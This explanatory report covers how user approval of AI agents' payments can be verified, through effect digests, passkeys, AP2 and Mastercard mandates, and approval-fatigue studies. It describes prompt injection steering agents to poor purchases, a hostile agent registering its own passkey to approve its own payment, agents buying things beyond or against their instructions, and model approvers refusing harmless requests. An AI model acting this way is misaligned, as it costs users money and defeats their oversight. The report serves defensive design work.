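HDP lets the issuer use any internal customer number as the user's identity. It also has an optional field for proof that the user is human, and one of the suggested proofs is a CAPTCHA token. Passing a CAPTCHA may suggest that a person was present, but it doesn't identify them. IPP recommends an identifier derived from a public key. Anyone can create such a key, so someone still has to connect it to its owner.

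HAID goes further by requiring a credential for a real and unique person, who appears under a different pseudonym at each service. This protects privacy, but a bank must know who is behind the pseudonym to hold the customer to a payment. *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) likewise starts every chain with a responsible human but does not settle how to identify that human.

### Chains across several companies

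A travel site might run the orchestrator, another company the flight-booking agent, and a bank the payment service. If they use different formats, the chain can break at each boundary between companies. HDP and IPP aren't interoperable. IPP software has to reject any token without a "Genesis Seal", a signature that links the token to Haberkamp's key, and HDP tokens don't have one.

Sharing a format isn't always enough either. With HDP's single key, the travel site's issuer would have to sign hops for the other company's agents, which Dalugoda calls awkward. The SPICE draft instead has every authorization server write to one registry under the same session number. Krishnan and colleagues say the servers don't have to share keys or coordinate directly, but the companies still have to agree on a registry and trust whoever hosts it. If the registry is permanently lost, nobody can verify the individual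 entries.

A company could translate the chain into its partner's format and sign the result, but the user's original signature wouldn't verify over the translated record. The bank would have to rely on the travel site's account of what the user asked for, unless it also received the original record and could read it.

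## Can the user sign the action itself?

A delegation chain begins with the sentence the user typed, and any later handover can distort it. A system can instead ask for the user's signature at the end, when the sub-agent has found a fare and a seller and is ready to pay. The user can then approve a charge of exactly USD 847 to a particular airline, which hadn't been settled when they typed the instruction, so their signature covers the action they might later dispute.

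Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built and tested a system of this kind, which they call Agent Step-Up (ASU). A gateway, which is a server outside the agent's control, sits between the agent and the payment service. For the flight, it would work like this:

1. The sub-agent sends the gateway the tool call it wants to make.
2. The gateway writes the call in a fixed format, stores it and computes its hash.
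3. The user opens a page from the gateway on their phone. It shows the payee, the amount and the other arguments of the stored call. Anything the agent wrote to explain itself appears in a separate box, marked as untrusted.
4. The user approves with a passkey, a private key that the phone uses only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The gateway checks the signature and executes the stored call once. If the agent comes back with different arguments, the gateway refuses.

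### Computing the digest for USD 847

The hash in step 2 is the effect digest. Kodathala and colleagues write Δ for the action with all its arguments, JCS for the RFC 8785 format that Agentic JWT also uses, and *h* for the digest:

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

With invented values and a few fields left out, JCS(Δ) for the flight might be this line of text:

`{"args":{"amount":847,"card":"card-1","currency":"USD","order":"K7Q2","payee":"airline-12"},"class":"pay","expires":"2026-12-05T14:08:00Z","session":"s-9","tool":"charge_card","user":"user-4821"}`

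The digest will be different if anyone changes 847 to 1400 or replaces the payee. The agent's explanation isn't part of Δ, so it has no effect on the digest.

The phone doesn't sign *h* directly. The gateway first computes a challenge

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({tag, *h*, id, *n*, *g*})),

where the tag names the version of the protocol, id identifies this approval request and *n* is a nonce. The last value, *g*, is the digest of any standing permission that the user grants at the same time, and is empty here. The phone signs *c* together with the web address of the approval page.

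In a dispute, a judge can recompute *h* from the saved call, and *c* from *h* and the other saved values. The judge then checks that the signed data contains *c* and verifies the signature with the user's public key. This test would fail if the operator had edited the saved call to hide an overcharge.

But the digest covers only what is in the call. The payment service needs an amount, a card and a payee, and may identify the flight only by an order number such as K7Q2. The user would then sign for order K7Q2 without seeing that the flight is on Thursday. To show the date on the approval page, the gateway has to get the order details from the airline. If it gets them from the agent, the user must again rely on the agent's description.

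### Dynamic linking and "what you see is what you sign"

For many online payments, the European Union already requires an approval tied to the individual transaction. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this "dynamic linking". The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either must invalidate the code. The bank must also protect the integrity of the information shown to the customer throughout the process.

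An effect digest extends this from two details to every argument of the call. This matters because a purchase can have the right payee and amount and still be wrong in another way. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests with a simulated approver, 20% of attacks succeeded when the page showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed everything. These figures depend on how often the researchers assumed a person would overlook each kind of change.

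The requirement to protect the display addresses an older problem with digital signatures. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen with coining the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, calls the statement "intrinsically wrong" because signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. A user can't recognize a flight to Tokyo from a hash of 64 hexadecimal characters, so they read a page and rely on software to make the page match the hash.

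If that software fails, an honest user may have to pay for something the screen never showed, and a dishonest user can blame the screen for a purchase they regret. Josang and Alfayyadh warn in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a compromised signing platform can wrongly impose liability on a signer or wrongly remove it.

Passkeys don't solve this, because the phone's signing component doesn't display the challenge. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, calls putting payment details in the challenge field a misuse of that field. One reason it gives is that regulations may require evidence that the user saw the details, which an ordinary passkey signature doesn't provide.

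In the W3C draft, the browser displays the payee and amount, and a malicious website can't bypass this step. The browser then adds those details to the data that the passkey signs, so the bank can verify what the browser displayed. W3C says Chrome and Edge already support this on several systems, and presents it as a way to meet the dynamic linking requirement. The user and the bank still have to trust the browser, but not the website. The draft's sample payment includes the payee, the card and the total, so a user buying a flight would still not see the departure date.

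### What the machine-checked model proves

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. The agent in the model is fully hostile. It chooses every tool call, writes every explanation and sees every signature. The results hold for any number of sessions.

The main result is that if a judge who has only the user's public key accepts a receipt, the user's passkey signed exactly that action, for exactly that approval request. This is key-level non-repudiation of the charge itself, and it holds even if the approval page is dishonest. It requires one assumption, closed enrolment, meaning only the holder of the user's device can register the user's first passkey. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with a MAC, every other property they checked still held, but this one failed because the gateway could have made the MAC itself.

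The further claim that the user approved the charge needs two more assumptions: the page shows the action the phone signs, and the user decides from the trusted part of the page. Kodathala and colleagues dropped each assumption in turn, and each time Tamarin found a way for the claim to fail.

| Assumption dropped | What can go wrong | Did the user's key still sign the exact action? |
| --- | --- | --- |
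| Closed enrolment | The agent registers its own passkey in the user's name and approves its own payment | No |
| Honest display | The page shows a charge of USD 847 while the phone signs a different one | Yes, but the user never saw that action |
| The user decides from the display | The user believes the agent's description and overlooks the real payee | Yes, but the user misunderstood that action |

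These assumptions are easiest to accept when only the agent is under suspicion. Kodathala and colleagues trust the gateway and treat the agent as the attacker, but in a dispute between a user and an operator, the operator may run the gateway. The operator could then have registered its own passkey as the user's or served a misleading approval page. The receipt would be stronger evidence if the user's bank ran the gateway. Whoever runs it should also keep a record of how the user registered the passkey and exactly what the approval page displayed.

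If all three assumptions hold, an approval also makes it much easier to establish what caused the payment. Hidden text may have led the sub-agent to propose a particular seller, but the payment wouldn't have gone through without the user's signature. The user can still complain that the agent misled them about the alternatives, but can't say that it paid without asking.

In the experiments, a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine stopped the same attacks as one on a separate phone, except in one scenario where only the phone version offered standing permissions. The similar results were expected because none of the experiments compromised the machine's display. The phone is still useful in a dispute because its signature is evidence that a third party can check.

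### Language models as approvers

Some operators have a language model, rather than a person, review their agents' requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's own description of the action, and 98% when they saw a page that the gateway had produced from the actual call. Every model improved, and the weakest refused 90%.

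The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the trusted page, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these false refusals came from the test materials, which had placeholder text instead of real email and file contents. The trusted page displayed this text, and 88 of the 103 false refusals gave the reason that the agent was about to send the placeholder instead of the report the user wanted. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholder can't explain the improvement on harmful requests, since the models would still have refused 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned the placeholder were counted as a miss.

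The study had no human subjects, so its figures don't show how people would respond to the same pages. A model's approval is also poor evidence of what the user wanted. Microsoft's approval design, which Kodathala and colleagues also tested, doesn't accept a language model's output where it requires a human decision.

### Approval records in agent software

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten agent runtimes, which are software packages for running agents, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's ADK. From reading the programming interfaces, they concluded that none of the runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned value, such as "approved: true". If the user denies approving the flight, the operator can show the judge an entry that its own staff could have written.

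Many of the runtimes also don't tie the approval firmly to the action. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this for eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, later code, or someone with access to the paused run or its stored data, could change the action after the user approved it. A fifth had a narrower weakness, and three passed. If an operator used one of the first four, even an honest record of the approval would leave doubt about whether the user approved this charge or another one.

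These results describe the built-in features. A developer can close several of the gaps by adding identifiers to approvals and controlling who can resume a paused run. The audit didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, three widely used coding agents.

### How carefully people read

The hardest assumption to defend is that the user decides based on what the display shows. Several recent studies have tested how people respond to agents' requests.

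Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

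| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

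The second row is closest to an approval page that shows only the call. People who saw the exact action still approved more than 40% of the harmful requests. The consequence display did best, but its advantage over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better than the full log to 3.8 points worse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had given it. One group had to approve every action and saw an honest, plain-language description each time. This group approved 40% of the actions that went too far. For example, 12 of 34 people let the agent buy travel insurance for USD 12, and 11 let it buy a lounge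 pass for USD 25.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Someone who agrees to buy insurance may have decided that they want it, and their approval then works as a new instruction. Asking for approval is therefore useful in a dispute about responsibility, because it settles whether the user consented to an unrequested purchase, although an approval from someone who didn't read the page looks the same.

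Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much lower figures. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making that check the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

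The studies' results probably differ so much because participants met bad requests at different rates. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's went too far, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to normal use, though most people will see bad requests even less often.

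Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this decline in attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read more closely when an agent asks about something larger. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they noticed a danger.

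Some people stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, finds that how closely people monitor an agent depends on the risk, their trust in the agent, the time they have and how tired they are.

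A user who signed for the wrong flight can plausibly claim not to have noticed, even if the page showed the details accurately. The gateway can weaken this denial by recording how long the page was open. A signature after two seconds is poor evidence that the user read the page, but a signature after 40 seconds, on a page with the date in large type, is much better evidence. How much a signature counts against someone who didn't read what they signed is a legal question.

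### Asking less often

For a single flight, approving the purchase before payment takes the user little effort, about as much as pressing "buy" on an airline's website, because the agent has already done the searching. But the user has to be available. If they typed the request and went to bed, the fare may be gone by morning. For an agent that makes dozens of small purchases a day, approving each one would take away most of the benefit of having an agent, and the user would soon stop reading the requests before approving them.

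A standing permission avoids the repeated prompts. In ASU, the user can tick "allow similar" when approving an action. The gateway then writes a grant based on that action, and the user's signature covers the grant. Under the grant, the agent can vary only some free text and the amount, up to a cap, and can never change the recipient. The grant applies to one tool in one session, for a limited time and number of uses.

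EU payment law has comparable exceptions, each limited to known payees or small amounts. Banks may skip the usual authentication for payments to payees on a list the customer has authenticated, and for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. They may also skip it for remote payments of up to EUR 30, within limits on how much or how often the customer pays this way.

The Tokyo booking doesn't fit either pattern, because the user doesn't know the seller before the search and the amount is large. Permission to pay any seller up to USD 1,500 would let the agent finish the booking overnight. But the user would have signed a limit, not the charge, and could again blame hidden text for an overpriced ticket. Signing the agent's whole plan in advance has the same problem, since the plan can't name a seller the agent hasn't found yet.

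Standing rules also don't seem to make people more careful. In Yan's study, one group set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still decided most cases one at a time. When the agent asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67% of them. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action. Part of the rule-setting group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

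Many experienced users grant very broad permissions. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code have created a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command. A record of such a rule proves that the user agreed to something, but it is almost no evidence that they agreed to a particular deletion.

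A more promising compromise is to ask the user to sign only actions with serious consequences. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that the user first sign a mandate listing the services and actions an agent may use. A hardware key then signs the agent's routine requests under that mandate. If the mandate lists an action as high-risk, the user must also sign the hash of that exact action with a passkey. Each request carries a mark showing whether the agent was acting within its mandate or a person approved the specific action. This would stop an operator from passing off a routine call as one the user had personally approved. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation. The FIDO Alliance has a working group on how standards should distinguish user-initiated actions from agent-initiated ones.

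Someone still has to decide which actions are serious enough to need the user's approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated users who became more likely to approve with every prompt. When the system asked about everything, 35% of attacks succeeded. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, and most of those were actions it no longer asked about. The ranking changed under different assumptions about this fatigue, so the simulation doesn't show which policy is best. For the flight, either policy would have asked the user about the payment.

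### Facts the user can't check

Even a careful user can't confirm everything that matters from an approval page. If the user asked for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, the page may show a charge of USD 847 for a flight on Tuesday, but the user can't tell whether another airline was selling a seat for USD 790 without repeating the search.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes getting such facts from independent parties. The model is the way institutions already control powerful people. A doctor can't prescribe certain drugs without a valid licence, a patient record and a check for drug interactions, each confirmed by a different authority. Nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. In the same way, an agent could plan freely but would have to collect evidence before any high-risk action:

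1. The agent declares the action to a hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent asks an independent service to confirm each fact. The service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and checks that nothing is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts. If they satisfy it, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.
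5. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

Salfeld-Nebgen's examples are prescribing a drug and releasing new software. For a software release, the required facts might include passed tests, two approving reviewers and no serious security flaws. There is a working proof of concept. For the flight, the airline could sign a statement that order K7Q2 is a Tuesday flight to Tokyo at USD 847, and a fare comparison service could sign one that it had found no lower fare a minute earlier, so neither could later deny its statement.

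The signatures prove that a service made a statement, not that the statement is true. A comparison service may leave out some airlines, or take a commission from others. Fares can also change between the check and the purchase. A short expiry limits this risk, but the agent then has to collect the evidence again if the user is slow to approve. Each extra service adds delay and cost, which may be reasonable for a prescription but is hard to justify for a USD 12 insurance policy.

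Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub doesn't check whether the declared action matches what the user wanted. If the orchestrator drops the user's "next Tuesday" and the sub-agent declares a Thursday flight, the airline can truthfully confirm the flight and the comparison service can truthfully confirm that it is the cheapest that day. The user would probably notice the wrong date on an approval page. A hub could therefore require the user's signature, tied to the same identifier, as additional evidence, so that the user checks the date and the comparison service checks the price.

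## How do payment systems tie a purchase to what the shopper approved?

A card payment passes through a merchant, a wallet or bank, a card network and a payment processor, and any of them can refuse it. If the merchant signs its offer and the shopper signs an approval, these companies can compare the two before any money moves. Payment companies are now building such systems, which are closer to everyday use than most other ways of proving what a user approved.

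Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a shopper approved or the limits within which an agent may buy. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, and the first version had separate mandates for the shopper's request, the final basket and the payment. The current version, 0.2, has only two types of mandate. The FIDO Alliance is taking over work on the specification.

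### Two mandates for one purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the shopper is buying. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers the amount, payee and card. Either mandate can be "closed", covering one specific purchase, or "open", setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

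The agent writes the contents of both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. The screen shows them to the shopper and asks for approval. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

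If the shopper is available when the agent finds the USD 847 fare, the purchase works like this:

1. The sub-agent asks the airline for a checkout. The airline returns a signed record *J* with the details of the order.
2. The sub-agent puts *J* in a Checkout Mandate, and the airline's name, the amount and the card in a Payment Mandate. Both mandates also contain a hash of *J*.
3. The trusted surface displays the mandates. The shopper approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
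4. The sub-agent sends the Payment Mandate to the shopper's wallet, which verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The sub-agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline checks that the hash matches its latest offer and starts the payment.
6. The airline's payment processor checks the payment against the same hash. The airline and the processor each sign a receipt.

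The hash has a different name in each mandate:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(*J*)

If someone attaches the Payment Mandate to a different order, the two values no longer match. *J* includes the airline's signature, which acts as a salt and keeps a card network from guessing the order.

The date on the screen can now come from the airline instead of the agent, and the airline can't later deny having offered the seat at USD 847. But AP2 leaves the contents of *J* to other standards, so the shopper will see a long stopover only if the airline lists it there.

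### Whose key signs for the shopper?

A "user-signed" mandate in AP2 may be signed by the company that provides the agent rather than by the shopper. The shopper's wallet can sign with a key that matches a digital credential from a bank or other issuer, or the company can run the approval screen and sign with its own key. The sample open mandates in the documentation name the signing key "agent-provider-key-1", so they use the second method.

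| Record | Who signs if the shopper is present | Who signs if the shopper is away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout record *J* | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates, with limits | No one, as the purchase doesn't need them | Shopper, or the agent's provider on the shopper's behalf |
| Closed mandates, for one purchase | Shopper, or the agent's provider on the shopper's behalf | Agent |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor |

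A merchant that trusts the provider may accept either method. But in a dispute between the shopper and the provider, the provider's signature is only the provider's own claim about what the shopper approved. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key away from the agent, which protects against a hijacked agent but not against a dishonest provider. One company may also fill several or all of the protocol's roles, so it could run the agent, the approval screen and the wallet.

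### Buying while the shopper is asleep

A shopper who wants the agent to book a flight overnight first signs open mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a flight, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on. The airline checks the limits on the order, and the wallet and the card network check the limits on the payment.

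Software must be able to check the limits. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several more, including an amount range, a list of allowed payees, a total budget and a range of payment dates.

| Part of the shopper's request | AP2's standard limit | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most USD 1,500 | Amount range | Wallet and card network |
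| Tokyo | None, apart from a list of acceptable flights | Airline |
| Next Tuesday | None, apart from a list of acceptable flights | Airline |
| Cheapest | None | No one |

The range of dates limits when the payment happens, not when the plane leaves, so it doesn't capture "next Tuesday". The price limit is also easy to get wrong, because the documentation specifies a whole number of cents but gives "100.50" as an example. A developer who assumed the field was in dollars and entered 1500 for USD 1,500, instead of 150000, would set a limit of USD 15.

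AP2 lets other organisations define new kinds of limit, so a group of airlines could add limits on the destination and departure date. Each new limit needs an exact procedure for checking it. Companies must treat a limit they don't recognise as failed, and the airline can then ask the shopper to come back and approve the purchase directly.

A requirement that the fare be the "cheapest" would be much harder to add. The airline is responsible for checking limits on the order, but it doesn't know every competitor's fares, and it wants to make the sale. Software could check a narrower rule, such as "the lowest fare on this website at the time of purchase". A signed statement from a fare comparison service, of the kind Salfeld-Nebgen proposes, could cover more sellers.

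### A valid purchase that the shopper didn't want

Suppose the airlines have added limits for destination and date, and the shopper signs "Tokyo, Tuesday, at most USD 1,500". At 3 a.m., the agent buys a USD 1,400 ticket with a nineteen-hour stopover, although a direct flight is available for USD 847.

| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Did the airline sign the USD 1,400 offer? | Yes |
| Is the signature on the limits valid? | Yes |
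| Did the agent sign with the key named in those limits? | Yes |
| Do the order and the payment contain the same hash? | Yes |
| Is the flight to Tokyo, and on Tuesday? | Yes |
| Is the price at most USD 1,500? | Yes |
| Was a cheaper seat on sale? | No one checked |
| Would the shopper accept the stopover? | No one checked |

TianPan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes an agent that reads "cheapest" as a basic economy ticket with no carry-on bag, and calls such purchases "correct-but-wrong". The shopper can reasonably object that they asked for the cheapest flight, and the agent's provider can correctly reply that the purchase was within the limits the shopper signed.

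This can happen even if the approval screen was accurate and the shopper read all of it. The screen correctly showed the destination, day and price limit. The shopper had asked for the cheapest flight and may have assumed that the agent would still look for it. Under AP2, the agent should repeat back its interpretation of the request, so an attentive shopper might notice that "cheapest" was missing, but they would also have to realise that the omission mattered.

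The mandates also have no field for the shopper's original sentence. If the agent left out "cheapest" when it turned the request into limits, an investigator with only the mandates couldn't tell that the shopper had used the word.

Hidden text on a web page could produce the same records, so they don't show what caused the choice. AP2's designers accept this. They list a prompt injection that leads the agent to make "poor purchase decisions" as a threat, and rely on the limits to cap the damage. For the flight, the shopper can't pay more than USD 653 above the cheapest fare, but they could lose the full price if the ticket is useless to them.

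The price cap protects the shopper less if the agent tries to buy twice, because two tickets at USD 1,400 would each pass it. Under AP2, the agent is supposed to wait for a signed rejection before it uses the same open mandate again, but wallets and card networks "MAY" reject a duplicate and are not required to. If both purchases went through, the records would show that the agent had used one permission twice, which would support the shopper's complaint.

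In *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a security analysis of the protocol's first version, Huang and Huang (2025) present signed mandates as a way to authorise purchases and hold the parties accountable. The mandates work well when a purchase breaks a limit, but they do little about a bad choice that stays within every limit.

A shopper can reduce this risk by letting the agent search before they sign anything. If the first search finds a fare of USD 847, they can set the limit at USD 900 instead of USD 1,500. They can also rule out the stopover by naming the few flights they would accept in AP2's list of acceptable items. This takes more effort than typing one sentence, and the agent may be unable to buy a ticket if fares rise overnight.

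### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification for the same kind of evidence. Google, quoted in Mastercard's announcement, calls it compatible with AP2. VI arranges the signatures in layers, each of which names the key that must sign the next one:

1. A credential provider, such as the shopper's bank, signs a credential that contains the public key of the shopper's device. It lasts about a year.
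2. The shopper's device signs what the shopper approved.
3. If the shopper is away, the agent signs the final purchase, using a key that the shopper named in layer 2.

In immediate mode, the shopper's phone signs the airline's USD 847 checkout and the payment details, and the agent only forwards them, so there is no third layer. This approval lasts about 15 minutes. In autonomous mode, the phone signs the limits and the agent's public key, and the agent can act within those limits for 24 hours to 30 days. When the agent chooses the USD 1,400 fare, it signs one record for the airline and another for the card network, each valid for about five minutes. The payment record's transaction ID must equal the hash in the checkout record, so nobody can combine a payment with a different order.

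This is stronger evidence for the key claim than an AP2 mandate that the agent's provider signed. A judge can follow the keys from the bank to the phone, and from the phone to the agent. The provider can't make the second layer without the shopper's device.

But VI distinguishes limits that software enforces, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions that only provide context, such as a product's name, brand, colour or size. Borthwick's Internet-Draft, which proposes further kinds of limit, sorts VI's existing limits into what the agent may buy and how it may pay. Neither group covers a comparison with other sellers' prices. "Tokyo, next Tuesday" would probably have to go in a description, in which case the shopper would sign it but no software would check it against the ticket.

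A description could still help the shopper in a dispute. If it read "cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday", the shopper's signature would prove that "cheapest" was part of the request, and the provider couldn't claim that the shopper had asked only for a flight under USD 1,500. Somebody would still have to decide whether the USD 1,400 ticket counted as the cheapest.

Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, objects more broadly that VI can prove that a cardholder authorised an agent, but not that the agent is trustworthy. The post promotes a product meant to fill that gap, but the objection is sound.

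The same problem arises with cryptocurrency. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402, a standard for crypto payments, while the shopper is away. A blockchain program could hold the shopper's money and enforce the USD 1,500 limit, so the shopper wouldn't have to rely on a wallet company to do it. But the program couldn't look up airline fares, so it would need an outside service to identify the cheapest one.

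### "What the user, and each role saw"

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (August 2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, criticises payment records of this kind. Luitel describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under USD 30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Luitel writes that AP2 can show the limits a shopper approved and the information each party received, but that it doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

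AP2 helps with purchases that nobody approved, provided that the merchant uses it. A merchant that follows AP2 must receive a valid Checkout Mandate before it completes an order. The shopper in Luitel's example approved none, so the merchant should have refused the sale. Fortune's version of the same article, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), therefore goes too far when its headline continues "but it's no help when it buys something you didn't approve". Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of Google's wider standard for online shopping, the protection applies only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support it.

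Luitel is right about the loss and the evidence. The AP2 specification explicitly leaves out how to resolve disputes and how to keep and retrieve the records. It states only that, if all the checks succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence "as to what the user, and each role saw".

AP2's designers don't seem to have answered Luitel directly, but they write in their published FAQ that they aim to supply evidence that helps card networks assign responsibility. They expect a network to compare the mandate the shopper signed with the disputed details. This division of labour is reasonable. It works well if the mandate specifies Tuesday and the ticket is for Thursday, but the mandate would contain nothing about the stopover for the network to compare.

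Luitel proposes that the agent's provider store the original request with the limits the shopper approved, so that investigators can see whether the translation was wrong. For the flight, they would find "cheapest" in the request but not in the limits. Including a salted hash of the request in the mandate would expose any later edit to the stored request.

AP2's privacy protections make the evidence harder to assemble. Each company gets only the records it needs, and the price limit goes to the wallet and the card network in the Payment Mandate. This protects the shopper, because an airline that knew about the USD 1,500 limit could raise its offer to USD 1,499. An airline that processes its own card payments may see the limit anyway. In a dispute, someone has to collect the Checkout Mandate from the agent or the airline, and the Payment Mandate from the agent or one of the payment companies,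 and match them by their hash. The designers write that an automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, but the current version doesn't include one.

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, which manages global standards for card payments, released a similar draft framework for card purchases by agents and asked for comments by the end of the month (EMVCo, 2026). It proposes "Intent Services", which authorised companies could use before, during and after a purchase to register, look up and manage what the shopper approved. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

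The framework focuses on permissions that last over time. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend up to USD 300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look fine, but a fourth could push the total over the limit, and a company that sees only that purchase can't tell. EMVCo presents the shared record as a complement to the signatures in Verifiable Intent. The record would help the Tokyo shopper mainly by making the signed limits easier to find, because the dispute is about a single purchase and a wish that wasn't included in those limits.

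### Rollout in 2026

In the newest large rollout, the shopper confirms each purchase. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that American Express and OpenAI began extending the service to eligible US subscribers of ChatGPT Plus in early December, after a November launch for ChatGPT Pro. The agent finds products and prepares the order, and the shopper checks the final cart before confirming. In the flight example, the shopper could reject the USD 1,400 fare before paying.

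Purchases made without the shopper present seem to be much rarer. In its documentation, Google expects AP2 to become critical "in the near future", when people start delegating purchases to agents. *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the vendor ATXP, describes a March 2026 pilot by the bank Santander in which an agent paid through Mastercard's network without a person taking part at the time. In a report on delegated shopping, Mastercard says only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously, and calls turning a shopper's intent into enforceable limits the decisive challenge.

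As a separate protection, Mastercard also wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the cards shoppers choose, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Tokenisation replaces the real card number with a substitute, which is less useful to a thief if stolen but doesn't by itself record what the shopper asked for.

No card network or bank appears to have published figures on disputes over agents' purchases. Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited in April, so there may have been few disputes to count. Without such figures, it is unclear whether signed mandates reduce disputes or how often shoppers complain about purchases within their limits.

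### American Express and the word "best"

American Express has gone further than the technical standards by promising to pay for some mistakes. In April 2026, it released a developer kit for agents' purchases and announced plans for Amex Agent Purchase Protection. One part of the kit, Intent Intelligence, records what the cardholder wants to buy to help approve payments and settle disputes. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reported in October that the Intent Intelligence Framework is meant to verify that intent before an agent completes a purchase.

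American Express says it will cover the charge if a registered agent sends it the intent that the cardholder approved and then buys something different. Luke Gebb, the executive in charge, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that a customer who asked for green shoes wouldn't have to pay if an agent bought a non-refundable red pair instead.

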